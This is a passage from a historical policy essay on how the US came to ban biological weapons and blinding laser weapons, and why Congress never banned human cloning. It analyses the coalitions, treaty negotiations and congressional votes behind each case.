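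Ramsden thought the review would have had no impetus without the "constant prodding and harassment" of critics such as McCarthy. But he thought domestic pressure alone would not have produced a ban on germ weapons, since most criticism concerned chemicals or the programme as a whole. He attributed the final choice to doubts about how the weapons would perform in war. The papers released since fit his account well.

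Democrats, who controlled Congress, led the coalition behind the review, with some Republican help. The coalition is harder to describe as one for banning germ weapons, because many of its members had asked for something else. A Republican administration chose the concession that would please its critics most while sacrificing the least militarily.

Support was much broader after the decision. Jacob Javits, a liberal Republican from New York, organised a letter praising it, which 35 of the 43 Republican senators signed. The White House (1969) thanked Bob Dole, a conservative senator from Kansas, for his endorsement. A Quaker lobbying group and several scientists who had served Democratic presidents wrote to congratulate Nixon. These messages show that the ban was easy to accept across party and ideological lines, but they came too late to have caused it. Some Republicans might have been less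 welcoming if a Democratic president had made the same announcement.

### A treaty for germs alone

Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The British minister Fred Mulley presented a draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 10 July 1969. As Guthrie shows, the draft banned the use of biological weapons in any circumstances, their production, and research aimed at producing them. A state that believed it had been attacked could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. A week before Mulley presented the draft, the American delegate had told the conference that his government was unsure whether it wanted a separate treaty. Nixon settled the question in November by supporting the aims of the British draft.

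The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, which would have required the United States to give up the nerve gas that Nixon had just decided to keep. In March 1971 the Soviet government accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone, and that summer the two powers submitted matching drafts. Countries did not sign a separate treaty on chemical weapons until 1993.

The BWC, which opened for signature in April 1972, was weaker than Mulley's draft because it did not prohibit research and it sent complaints to the Security Council, where permanent members could veto action. Still, it went well beyond the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the protocol works like a contract. It bans first use between its parties, but lets them own the weapons and retaliate if an enemy violates it. Under the BWC, each party gives up the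 weapons regardless of what other states do.

### Why the Senate took until 1974

The United States had proposed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and then failed to ratify it. In his speech, Meselson blamed a lobby made up of the American Chemical Society, the Army's chemical service, the American Legion and parts of the chemical industry. Supporters had expected an easy win and not organised, so the Senate sent the protocol back to committee, where it stayed. Nixon submitted it again in 1970, stating that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

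Most countries that had joined the protocol thought it did cover them. So did Fulbright's committee, which held hearings in March 1971 and asked the administration to reconsider. The full Senate seems to have been more tolerant of the chemicals. In August 1970, it had voted 62 to 22 against an amendment that would have cut off money for the military use of herbicides, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 497* (1970). But the committee controlled whether the protocol reached the floor, and the BWC was delayed along with it.

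No one of consequence was defending biological weapons. Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, told President Ford in late 1974 that earlier attempts to ratify the Geneva Protocol had failed because of a dispute over tear gas and herbicides (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*). He expected no difficulty with the Biological Weapons Convention once that dispute was settled, and he had been looking for a compromise with senators including the Democrats Fulbright and Hubert Humphrey.

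Under the compromise, the government kept its reading of the protocol but gave up most uses of the chemicals as a matter of national policy. It would not be the first to use herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation inside its bases and around their edges. It would use tear gas first only to save lives, for example to control rioting prisoners, rescue downed aircrew, protect convoys behind the lines, or spare civilians an enemy was using as a screen.

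Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official during the 1969 review, called this "the worst of both worlds" in a letter to Fulbright (Richardson 1974). He argued that the exceptions were closer to policing than to warfare, so the United States could have accepted the stricter reading and kept nearly all of them. By insisting on its own reading, it left other countries free to use gas and herbicides in ways it had renounced for itself.

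The committee still accepted the compromise. Iklé announced Ford's position at a hearing on 10 December, and six days later the Senate approved both treaties, the BWC by 90 to 0. American troops had left Vietnam in 1973, which must have made the concession on herbicides easier. Ford signed the instruments of ratification on 22 January 1975 and issued the order limiting the chemicals that April, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

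### Weak verification and Soviet cheating

In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé admitted to the senators that it would be difficult to verify that closed societies were obeying the BWC, especially its ban on development. He recommended ratification anyway. He argued that the weapons were of doubtful military use, so the United States was giving up no real option and could accept weak verification. He also considered them morally repugnant and thought a widely supported treaty might discourage a secret competition that would harm international cooperation in biology.

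Iklé then warned that the treaty's weak verification "should not be misconstrued as a precedent" for arms agreements where these special conditions did not hold. By his reasoning, the more useful a weapon is, the more a country needs to know that its rivals have given it up too. Supporters of a superintelligence treaty can cite the BWC as proof that rival powers can agree on a ban, but Iklé's warning implies that they should not use it to argue that inspections are unnecessary.

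The Soviet Union ratified the BWC but violated it. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes that President Yeltsin later admitted that the offensive programme had continued throughout the Cold War. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found that explanation plausible, but in the 1990s he led the investigation that traced the outbreak to the plant.

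Iklé was therefore right that cheating would be hard to prove, but too hopeful about discouraging competition. Soviet leaders evidently valued germ weapons despite their large nuclear arsenal, though they may have overestimated the weapons or assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States did not restart its own programme when it began to suspect that the Soviets had one. This suggests that Nixon's advisers believed what they wrote about the weapons' low value, and that the American ban did not depend on Soviet good faith.

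### Filling the gaps

The BWC binds governments and requires them to enforce the ban at home. Congress did not make it a federal crime for individuals to develop or possess biological weapons until 1990. Herb Kohl, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, introduced the bill in 1989, and neither chamber recorded a vote against it. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it. As with the 1974 vote, there was little left to oppose, and the law allowed defensive research to continue.

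Verification was much more contentious. From 1995, the treaty's parties negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but might expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. Iklé had also believed that germ programmes were hard to detect, but he had used this to argue that a treaty without inspections was acceptable.

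The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and otherwise before the next review conference, due by 2027. The convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system to verify compliance.

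## How blinding laser weapons came to be banned

Blinding lasers were a newer technology than germ weapons, and no army seems to have had them in large numbers when 44 countries agreed to ban them in October 1995. Even so, the ban came 22 years after Sweden first proposed one. The American government opposed a ban until a few weeks before the final negotiations, then supported it and supplied much of the wording.

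### Sweden and the Red Cross

Arkin (1995), *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, dates the first Swedish proposal to 1973. Militaries were then starting to use lasers as rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target by bouncing a beam off it. The beams sometimes injured soldiers' eyes in training, and McCall (1997), *Blinded by the Light*, suggests that these accidents may have given weapons designers the idea of attacking eyes and sensors on purpose.

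Sweden tried again in 1986, when it and Switzerland proposed a resolution at an international Red Cross conference. The draft suggested that the laws of war might already forbid using lasers against people, because of the suffering they would cause. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, drew on her own experience of the negotiations in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She writes that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought the subject was science fiction. Sweden met the same indifference at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987.

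The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and eye doctors worked out what the beams would do to a person, and surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. That comparison mattered because opponents of a ban had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but the great majority wanted a treaty on it.

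In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch replied to opponents of a ban that lasers would not replace bullets. A soldier cannot easily tell from a distance whether a laser has worked, so he would probably shoot as well, and a blinded enemy is easier to kill. Studies of past wars had also found that about 10% of casualties were permanently disabled and 60% recovered completely, whereas blindness from a laser would be permanent. The US Army's lawyers, however, had concluded in 1988 that using a laser against people was lawful even if it blinded them for life, and they repeated this in 1994.

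In 1993, France and other members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked for a conference to tighten its protocol on landmines, which were maiming civilians in large numbers. The conference gave Sweden an opportunity to pursue a ban on blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck credits persistent Swedish pressure with making room on the agenda for a new protocol. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke favoured a ban on blinding with lasers.

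By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". The members were likely to decide by consensus, so American opposition alone could have stopped the ban.

### Pressure in Washington

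The Red Cross had meanwhile started a public campaign. In September 1994 it published a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and several human rights groups joined the campaign. In June 1995 the European Parliament voted 247 to 3, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking for tighter rules on landmines and a ban on lasers that can blind.

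That spring, Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was marketing a laser called the ZM-87 at arms fairs in Asia and the Middle East. Its sales leaflet said that one of the laser's main uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Norinco claimed that the beam could injure a naked eye two to three kilometres away, and an eye behind a magnifying sight at almost five. Doswald-Beck thought this helped the campaign, because officials who had expected such weapons only in the distant future could see that they were already for sale.

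In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapons, five of them in active development, and by September it had found six more programmes. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier would mount on an M-16 rifle. The Army described it as a way to disable enemy sensors and sights, but acknowledged that it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. If the beam hit plain binoculars or a gunsight, the lenses would stay intact and concentrate the light into the user's eye.

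Campaigners also appealed to concern for American soldiers. *Laser Warfare's Blinding Effect*, an August 1995 opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, warned that the government could care for only 1,000 blinded veterans at a time and had almost 1,500 waiting. That month, the Blinded Veterans Association passed a resolution supporting a ban. Goggles can block one wavelength, but a weapon can fire several, so American troops would have had no reliable protection if the lasers spread. Meselson had used a similar argument against germ weapons.

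In Congress, the pressure initially came from three Democrats: Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Representatives Lane Evans of Illinois and Ronald Dellums of California. In December 1994 and January 1995, they wrote to President Clinton and his secretaries of state and defence to ask for American support for a ban. Clinton answered Leahy and Evans that February, arguing that a push on lasers would draw effort away from landmines.

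A Senate speech of 29 September, almost certainly by Leahy, lists the Pentagon's other objections (Congressional Record, 1995). Officials had said a ban was unnecessary because nobody planned to develop blinding weapons, but also that such weapons were easy to develop and already existed. They had also said that lasers worked badly in poor weather and that a ban would deter soldiers from using rangefinders. The senator replied that American and other forces had used ordinary lasers many thousands of times in the Gulf War, with only one or two known eye injuries, so it should not be hard to distinguish ordinary lasers from weapons. By his account, the Pentagon conceded that it had no military requirement for weapons that destroy eyesight.

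On 31 July 1995, prompted by Leahy and Evans, a larger group of members of Congress wrote to urge William Perry, the defence secretary, to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. Arkin and Doswald-Beck count 51 signers and Human Rights Watch counts 48, in either case fewer than one member in ten. The letter's bipartisanship is not established, because neither Arkin nor Doswald-Beck names the other signers, and Democrats held about 250 seats in the two chambers and could have supplied every signature.

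### Perry's reversal

On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. Arkin describes an intense and often emotional debate inside the Pentagon that summer.

Accounts differ on what started the debate. Doswald-Beck credits the May publication by Human Rights Watch, the press coverage and further contacts by the Red Cross with prompting a high-level study. Arkin also mentions Anthony Zinni, the general who commanded the withdrawal of UN forces from Somalia in early 1995. The Pentagon had sent Zinni three experimental lasers, and he forbade his troops to use them to dazzle or temporarily blind people. Both writers had a stake in the campaign's success, Doswald-Beck as a Red Cross lawyer and Arkin as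 a consultant to Human Rights Watch. But the pressure did come before the decision, and the first letters from Congress came months before it.

Perry may have been easy to persuade. The *Washington Post*, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, reported that he found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons over two decades without bringing any fully into service. Human Rights Watch had concluded from interviews with people in the programmes that the weapons had very limited military value.

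The Army awarded a production contract for its rifle laser on 31 August, the day before Perry's announcement, and said afterwards that it would still go ahead because the weapon was not specifically designed to blind. On 5 October, Perry's deputy, John White, ordered it to stop. General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, obeyed but protested that the programme was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war, according to *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind*, an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1995).

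Sources differ on the size of the contract. Human Rights Watch, citing Pentagon officials, put it at $16.8 million for 50 prototypes and 25 low-power training versions. The Roanoke Times and Arkin give $12 million for 20 weapons. The larger figure fits better with the Senate speech, which also mentions 75 systems, and with The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, which reported that the Army had already spent $23 million and was due to spend $17 million more. The smaller figure may describe a first instalment. Full production of about 2,500 weapons would have cost $250 million to $275 million.

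The cancellation is the best evidence that the United States gave up something. The Army had a weapon nearly ready and a legal argument for keeping it, and its civilian superiors overruled it. But the Pentagon's spokesman said the laser had little real value and its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. Withdrawing another laser gun, the Dazer, may not have been a concession. In the Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden*, a spokesman for the special operations forces said they had decided to withdraw it before Perry's announcement and not as a direct result of it.

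### What the protocol says

The Red Cross wanted a broad rule: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." Most delegations in Vienna would have accepted a version limited to lasers. The United States rejected the phrase "method of warfare" as ambiguous, because it had caused difficulties over the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Britain and the United States also worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be charged with a war crime. The German delegation answered that the conference should worry about potential victims, not potential war criminals.

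On the evening of 3 October, a few of the states most concerned privately agreed on the main terms and presented them as the only possible compromise. The final protocol has four short articles.

| Clause | What it says | Who pressed for it | What it leaves allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1, the weapon | No use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions | United States; the Red Cross for the words on combat functions | Lasers designed for other purposes; making and keeping the banned kind |
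| Article 1, the victim | The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses | United States | Arguably, beams aimed at people using binoculars or gunsights |
| Article 1, transfer | No transfer of the banned weapons to anyone | Austria, with most delegations | Making them for one's own forces |
| Article 2 | States must take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blinding by any laser system, including training | Britain and the United States wanted the duty to fall on states | Accidents that happen despite the precautions |
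| Article 3 | The ban does not cover incidental blinding from legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment | United States and Britain; France also wanted to protect such uses | Rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack sensors |
| Article 4 | Blindness must be irreversible and seriously disabling, with vision below 20/200 using both eyes | United States and a few others wanted a figure | Temporary blinding; probably the loss of one eye |

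The words "specifically designed" could have left a larger gap, because the French delegate took them to mean "exclusively". A manufacturer could then have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function. The Americans said they did not read the phrase that way, and the Red Cross persuaded the delegates to write the American reading into the text. A weapon therefore falls under the ban if any of its combat functions is to blind the naked eye. It is still hard to prove what a designer intended. The American rifle laser could blind people, but the Army maintained that its purpose was to disable equipment.

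"Unenhanced vision" is the more troubling phrase, because soldiers often look at the enemy through magnifying lenses. Arkin reads the protocol as protecting only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck partly disagrees. She argues that if a soldier aims a laser at someone holding binoculars, the blindness is deliberate, so it does not fall under Article 3's exception for incidental blinding. Her argument rules out that exception, but Article 1 still bans only weapons designed to blind unenhanced eyes. The American government had not always made this distinction. When Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary, condemned possible Soviet blinding lasers in 1987, he did not exempt those aimed at people using binoculars.

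Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The delegates did not ban production, though governments could have done so without inspections, as they had in the Biological Weapons Convention. The delegates also did not adopt an Austrian clause committing states to consult one another about compliance, mainly because they ran out of time.

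China did not obstruct the ban, despite the ZM-87. Its delegate criticised one German draft as too weak because it would not have covered a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. Afterwards, there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale.

### The same conference failed on landmines

The Vienna conference was held to address landmines, but the delegates could not agree on them. Arkin calls the laser protocol the conference's only success. Clinton's worry that lasers would take time away from mines seems misplaced, since the chairman of the laser talks had set aside only four half-days for lasers.

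The same governments negotiated over blinding lasers and landmines in the same weeks. Landmines had much more public attention, and the resolutions that mentioned lasers usually added them to a text about mines. Leahy and Evans opposed both weapons. If public pressure had decided the outcome, landmines should have been easier to ban.

But armies were using mines, and they had hardly begun to use blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch used this to argue for a laser ban in 1995, noting that it would not take away "weapons upon which they have come to rely". Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle, which may be a slight exaggeration. British warships carried lasers to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s, and McCall repeats claims that they caused Argentine losses in the Falklands War, though a British spokesman said there was no evidence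 that anyone had used them. American military intelligence also thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War.

The comparison supports the view of Barnett and colleagues that governments ban weapons they can do without, but it does not prove that they ban only those. The members agreed on tighter rules for mines when the conference resumed in 1996, and the US Senate approved those rules in 1999. In 1997, more than 120 countries signed a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

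### A Senate vote without names

Clinton sent the laser protocol to the Senate in January 1997, and the Senate took more than eleven years to approve it. There is little sign that anyone opposed it during that time. In April 2008, Bellinger, speaking for George W. Bush's administration, explained that the United States examines treaties on armed conflict closely and is often slower than its allies to ratify them. He called the protocol and the four other treaties he presented with it "not contentious". The American Bar Association had urged the Senate to approve all five.

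The protocol did not require the U.S. armed forces to change anything. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) records the Defense Department's assurance that it had no "plans or desire" to develop or use blinding lasers. The committee noted that the protocol was based on the Pentagon's own policy. It also thought the protocol helped the military by confirming that other battlefield lasers are legitimate. By then 89 states had joined, including every other NATO member.

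On 23 September 2008, Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the Senate to vote once on 17 items from its treaty calendar, including extradition agreements with European countries, a tax convention with Iceland and two revisions of the international radio regulations. He then requested a division, in which senators vote by standing and the clerk records no names. The presiding officer announced that two-thirds of those present had voted in favour. The Congressional Record (2008) gives no totals either, so we can't tell whether the parties voted differently or how many senators were present.

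The Congressional Record shows that the Senate attached one statement of its understanding that anyone judging a commander's decision must consider only the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. The statement addressed the same fear of war crimes charges that Britain and the United States had raised in Vienna.

Democrats therefore led the known pressure in Congress, a Democratic administration changed the policy, and a Republican administration asked the Senate to approve the resulting ban. This is good evidence that both parties accepted the ban, but it provides little evidence about whether Republicans helped bring it about.

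### Dazzlers

A dazzler is a laser that briefly overwhelms a person's sight with bright light. American forces in Iraq used them at checkpoints to warn drivers who were approaching too fast or failing to stop. The Senate committee considered them lawful because they were not specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

A beam strong enough to dazzle someone far away may permanently injure someone closer. To avoid this, a soldier would have to set the right power for the exact distance and allow for smoke and dust. Some eye doctors and laser specialists doubted that anyone could build a laser that blinded people temporarily but never permanently.

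Just before the protocol took effect in July 1998, Human Rights Watch warned that dazzlers might be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". It acknowledged that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding weapons since 1995, but said that designers seemed to be adapting others, including the Army's rifle laser, into dazzlers. It also obtained a 1996 American intelligence assessment that described Russia as the world leader in developing blinding lasers.

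Jack Daly (1999), a US Navy lieutenant, complained to Congress that the treaty's definition of a blinding laser left a loophole because it covers only permanent blindness. He cited his own experience of an April 1997 incident as evidence that lasers were still a threat as inhumane weapons.

Later accusations have also involved injuries less severe than permanent blindness as the protocol defines it. In 2018 the United States accused China of causing minor eye injuries to two American airmen with lasers near its base in Djibouti. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded Filipino crew members. China rejected both accusations. Even if they were true, the protocol probably did not forbid the acts described, since neither government reported permanent blindness.

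## Why Congress never banned human cloning

Reproductive cloning was as unpopular in Congress as germ weapons and blinding lasers were by the time the Senate voted on them. "We are all against human cloning," Connie Mack, a Republican senator from Florida, said in February 1998 (Congressional Record, *Human Cloning Prohibition Act*, 1998). Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, believed that no senator supported it. Yet Congress voted on bans in 1998, 2001, 2003 and 2007 without enacting one. Members disagreed about research cloning, which destroys the embryo, and each side preferred no law to one that settled the question against it.

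### What the public wanted

Most Americans agreed with Mack. In Gallup's May 2001 poll *Americans Oppose Human Cloning*, 89% of respondents said the law should not allow human cloning and 9% said it should.

Public support for research cloning varied with the wording of the question. In November 2001, Gallup asked about cloning that would not lead to a birth but might help to find treatments for diseases, and 54% were in favour and 41% against (Jones and Carroll, *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, 2001). Six months later, Gallup asked about cloning human embryos for medical research, and only 34% were in favour and 61% against (*Cloning Humans Turn Off Most Americans*, 2002). Some people may have changed their minds, but the wording probably explains most of the difference, because only the first question mentioned treatments and only the second mentioned embryos. Campaigners on either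 side could cite a poll in which most Americans agreed with them.

In the 2002 poll, about 60% of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike opposed cloning embryos for research. Views on abortion mattered much more than party. People who called themselves "pro-choice" favoured research cloning by 50% to 45%, while people who called themselves "pro-life" opposed it by 77% to 20%. The two parties in Congress had taken opposite sides on abortion, so this disagreement divided them there.

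### A rushed vote in the Senate

In January 1998, Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced that he intended to clone a human being. On 5 February, Christopher Bond of Missouri and other Republican senators introduced a bill that would have made creating a human embryo by cloning punishable by up to ten years in prison. Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a rival bill that banned only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb. It relied on fines and would have lapsed after ten years.

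Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, tried to take Bond's bill to the Senate floor without a committee hearing. Feinstein began a filibuster. Lott needed 60 votes to end it but got 42, with 54 against. Every vote in favour came from a Republican who opposed abortion, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. Lisa Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld that 11 Republicans voted with the Democrats.

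Mack, one of the 11, told the Senate that he, his wife, daughter, brother and both parents had all had cancer, and asked for time to hear from patients. Strom Thurmond, a conservative from South Carolina whose daughter had diabetes, worried that the bill would stop research into replacing the cells that make insulin. Seventy-one patient groups and scientific organisations opposed the bill, as did 27 Nobel laureates. Bond answered that the bill would not stop any research already under way, and accused drug and biotechnology companies of wanting to profit from cloned embryos.

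After Bond's bill was blocked, nobody made a serious attempt to pass the narrower Feinstein-Kennedy bill. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's main lobby, had said that it preferred this bill to Bond's, but that Congress did not need to legislate because the FDA intended to regulate any attempt to clone a person. Kennedy himself had told the Senate that it did not need to act at once, since no reputable scientist wanted to clone human beings and nobody yet knew how.

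### The House votes for a full ban

That reassurance became harder to give after two teams announced, in December 2000 and January 2001, that they would try to clone people. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and physician, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored a bill to ban making cloned embryos for any purpose. Violators faced up to ten years in prison, and those who profited faced civil penalties of at least $1 million. The bill also banned imports of products derived from cloned embryos. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, offered a substitute that would have banned reproductive cloning but allowed cloning for research.

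Both proposals therefore had bipartisan sponsors. But the committee approved Weldon's bill 18 to 11 along party lines, according to National Journal's *Divided Committee OKs Ban on Human Cloning* (2001). On 31 July the House rejected Greenwood's substitute 178 to 249 and then passed Weldon's full ban 265 to 162.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *The U.S. Congress Votes on Human Cloning* (2001) gives the party split on the full ban: Republicans 200 to 19, Democrats 63 to 143, and both independents in favour. The party difference follows from those figures:

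- Republicans voting yes: 200 ÷ (200 + 19) = 91.3%
- Democrats voting yes: 63 ÷ (63 + 143) = 30.6%
- Party difference: 91.3 − 30.6 = 60.7, or about 61 points

This was a party unity vote, but the bill would have lost by 202 to 225 if the 63 Democrats who voted for it had all voted no.

According to the Center, many of them were social and economic conservatives from closely contested districts, and another large group were pro-labour Catholics from blue-collar areas. A few were traditional white southern conservatives. The Center also counted 12 liberals, eight of whom had perfect voting records on abortion rights. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent and a socialist, voted for the ban alongside Tom DeLay of Texas, the conservative Republican whip. Every California Democrat who voted opposed it. The Center regretted this because it wanted liberals to oppose designer babies and feared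 they were leaving the cause to the religious right.

Most of the Democrats who voted for the bill thus came from the part of their party closest to the Republicans on social issues. Their votes made its support bipartisan, if "substantial" is read generously, but only a minority of them made it cross-ideological.

*Human Cloning Ban*, published by the anti-abortion group Human Life Action, charts how each member voted. Only 20 members, 13 Democrats and seven Republicans, voted for Greenwood's substitute and then for the full ban after the substitute failed. Four voted against both. So 423 of the 427 members who took part voted for at least one measure against reproductive cloning, but fewer than 5% showed they would compromise by voting for both.

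| Vote | Proposal | Result | Republicans, yes–no | Democrats, yes–no | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, February 1998 | End debate on taking up the full ban | 42–54; 60 needed | 42–11 (79%) | 0–43 (0%) | 79 |
| House, July 2001 | Substitute sparing research | 178–249 | 25–194 (11%) | 153–53 (74%) | 63 |
| House, July 2001 | Full ban | 265–162 | 200–19 (91%) | 63–143 (31%) | 61 |
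| House, February 2003 | Full ban | 241–155 | 198–16 (93%) | 42–139 (23%) | 69 |
| House, June 2007 | Ban sparing research | 204–213; two-thirds needed | 14–182 (7%) | 190–31 (86%) | 79 |

The party split on the 2001 substitute comes from Human Life Action's chart, with two members' party labels corrected. The 2003 and 2007 figures come from ProPublica's *House Vote 39* and *House Vote 439*.

In February 2003, the House again rejected a substitute that would have allowed cloning for research, this time by 174 to 231, and then passed Weldon's ban. The share of Democrats who supported the ban fell from 31% in 2001 to 23%, partly because at least seven of its earlier Democratic supporters missed the vote.

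### The Senate stalls again

President George W. Bush supported the full ban, so after July 2001 it needed only the approval of the Senate, which Democrats now controlled. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored a companion to Weldon's bill, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat who supported abortion rights, joined him. Feinstein and Kennedy again proposed to ban only reproductive cloning. In December, Republican leaders tried to attach a six-month moratorium on all human cloning to an unrelated bill, but gave up when they could not find 60 votes, according to BioCentury's *Senate cloning vote deferred* (2001).

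By late March 2002, the Brownback and Feinstein bills each seemed to be a few votes short of a majority. In June, both sides considered concessions. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, thought about adding tighter laboratory controls to their own bill, which permitted research cloning. Brownback and Landrieu asked colleagues whether they would accept a moratorium instead of a permanent ban. Neither offer won enough support, and the Senate put off the vote. It didn't vote on the House's 2003 bill either.

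Bush's own advisers also disagreed about research cloning. According to *Human Cloning* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning in July 2002, but split 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Two of the ten had no ethical objection to the research and had switched sides late because they wanted more time for discussion. Some members complained that the result hid a majority who accepted research cloning in principle.

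### Left-wing allies of the anti-abortion movement

Some supporters of a full ban were not conservatives. Jeremy Rifkin, who had campaigned against biotechnology for more than twenty years, thought cloning would subject children to the standards of an assembly line. Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, objected that researchers would need many eggs, and that women would have to take hormones and undergo surgery to provide them. She and a Catholic spokesman both testified for the Weldon bill.

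In January 2002, Rifkin released a statement supporting a ban on both kinds of cloning. Sources give 64, 67 or 68 signers. *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021), on the website of Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends, lists among them the historian Howard Zinn, the journalist Naomi Klein and the director of a group that worked to widen access to abortion. The signers acknowledged that they might disagree about reproductive issues. They objected to companies patenting cloned embryos, to a market in women's eggs, and to the prospect of a "commercial eugenics movement".

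Wesley J. Smith, a writer who called himself a follower of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, was delighted by the alliance against cloning. In the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*, he argued that the press had wrongly treated cloning as a fight between religious conservatives and scientists. He noted that 21 House members who backed the Weldon bill had voted for abortion rights at least 75% of the time. Smith was not a neutral observer, since he had signed Rifkin's statement. Rifkin told Smith he was "very uncomfortable" working with people whose other positions he rejected, but thought the real division was between those who saw human life as valuable in itself and those who judged it by its usefulness. Rifkin also wrote a newspaper article against cloning with William Kristol, the editor of the conservative *Weekly Standard*.

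Many of the signers soon had second thoughts. When The American Prospect followed up with them for *Sins of Petition*, Zinn asked what the difference was between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, had misread the statement and signed an opposing petition. Norsigian and the sociologist Todd Gitlin moved to a milder petition from the Center for Genetics and Society, which asked for a moratorium on research cloning. Some signers of that petition then withdrew too, including the political theorist Michael Walzer, who felt that it brought them too close to Brownback. The magazine was plainly hostile to Rifkin's campaign, but that doesn't easily account for what the signers themselves said.

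Several large organisations on the left also stayed out of the alliance. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth took part, but the Sierra Club, Planned Parenthood and the National Organization for Women did not. Anti-abortion campaigners still found their new allies useful. The National Right to Life Committee ran advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators, saying that environmental and women's health organisations supported the Brownback bill. One signer of the Center's petition, the sociologist Herbert Gans, withdrew because he thought such use had changed the petition's political meaning.

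Rifkin's statement came six months after the House had passed the Weldon bill, so it cannot explain that vote. It was aimed at the Senate, where it did not win over enough Democrats. Norsigian's testimony came before the House vote, but in August 2001 the Center, which wanted a strong movement on the left, admitted that only anti-abortion conservatives and biomedical interests had mobilised in any numbers.

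### The defenders of research

The alliance against the full ban also crossed party lines, and it was better organised. The Biotechnology Industry Organization had more than 1,000 clients, according to National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001), and it worked with patients' groups whose members hoped for treatments. A patient's body would probably not reject stem cells made from an embryo cloned from that patient. People with diabetes or cancer could make that case to Thurmond or Mack much better than a company could.

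In the Senate, Feinstein and Kennedy had help from Specter and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who opposed abortion but saw research cloning as a different matter. Hatch introduced a bill in 2005 to ban reproductive cloning but allow research cloning. The Washington Post (2002) reported that some libertarians and a former adviser to President Reagan also spoke against a full ban.

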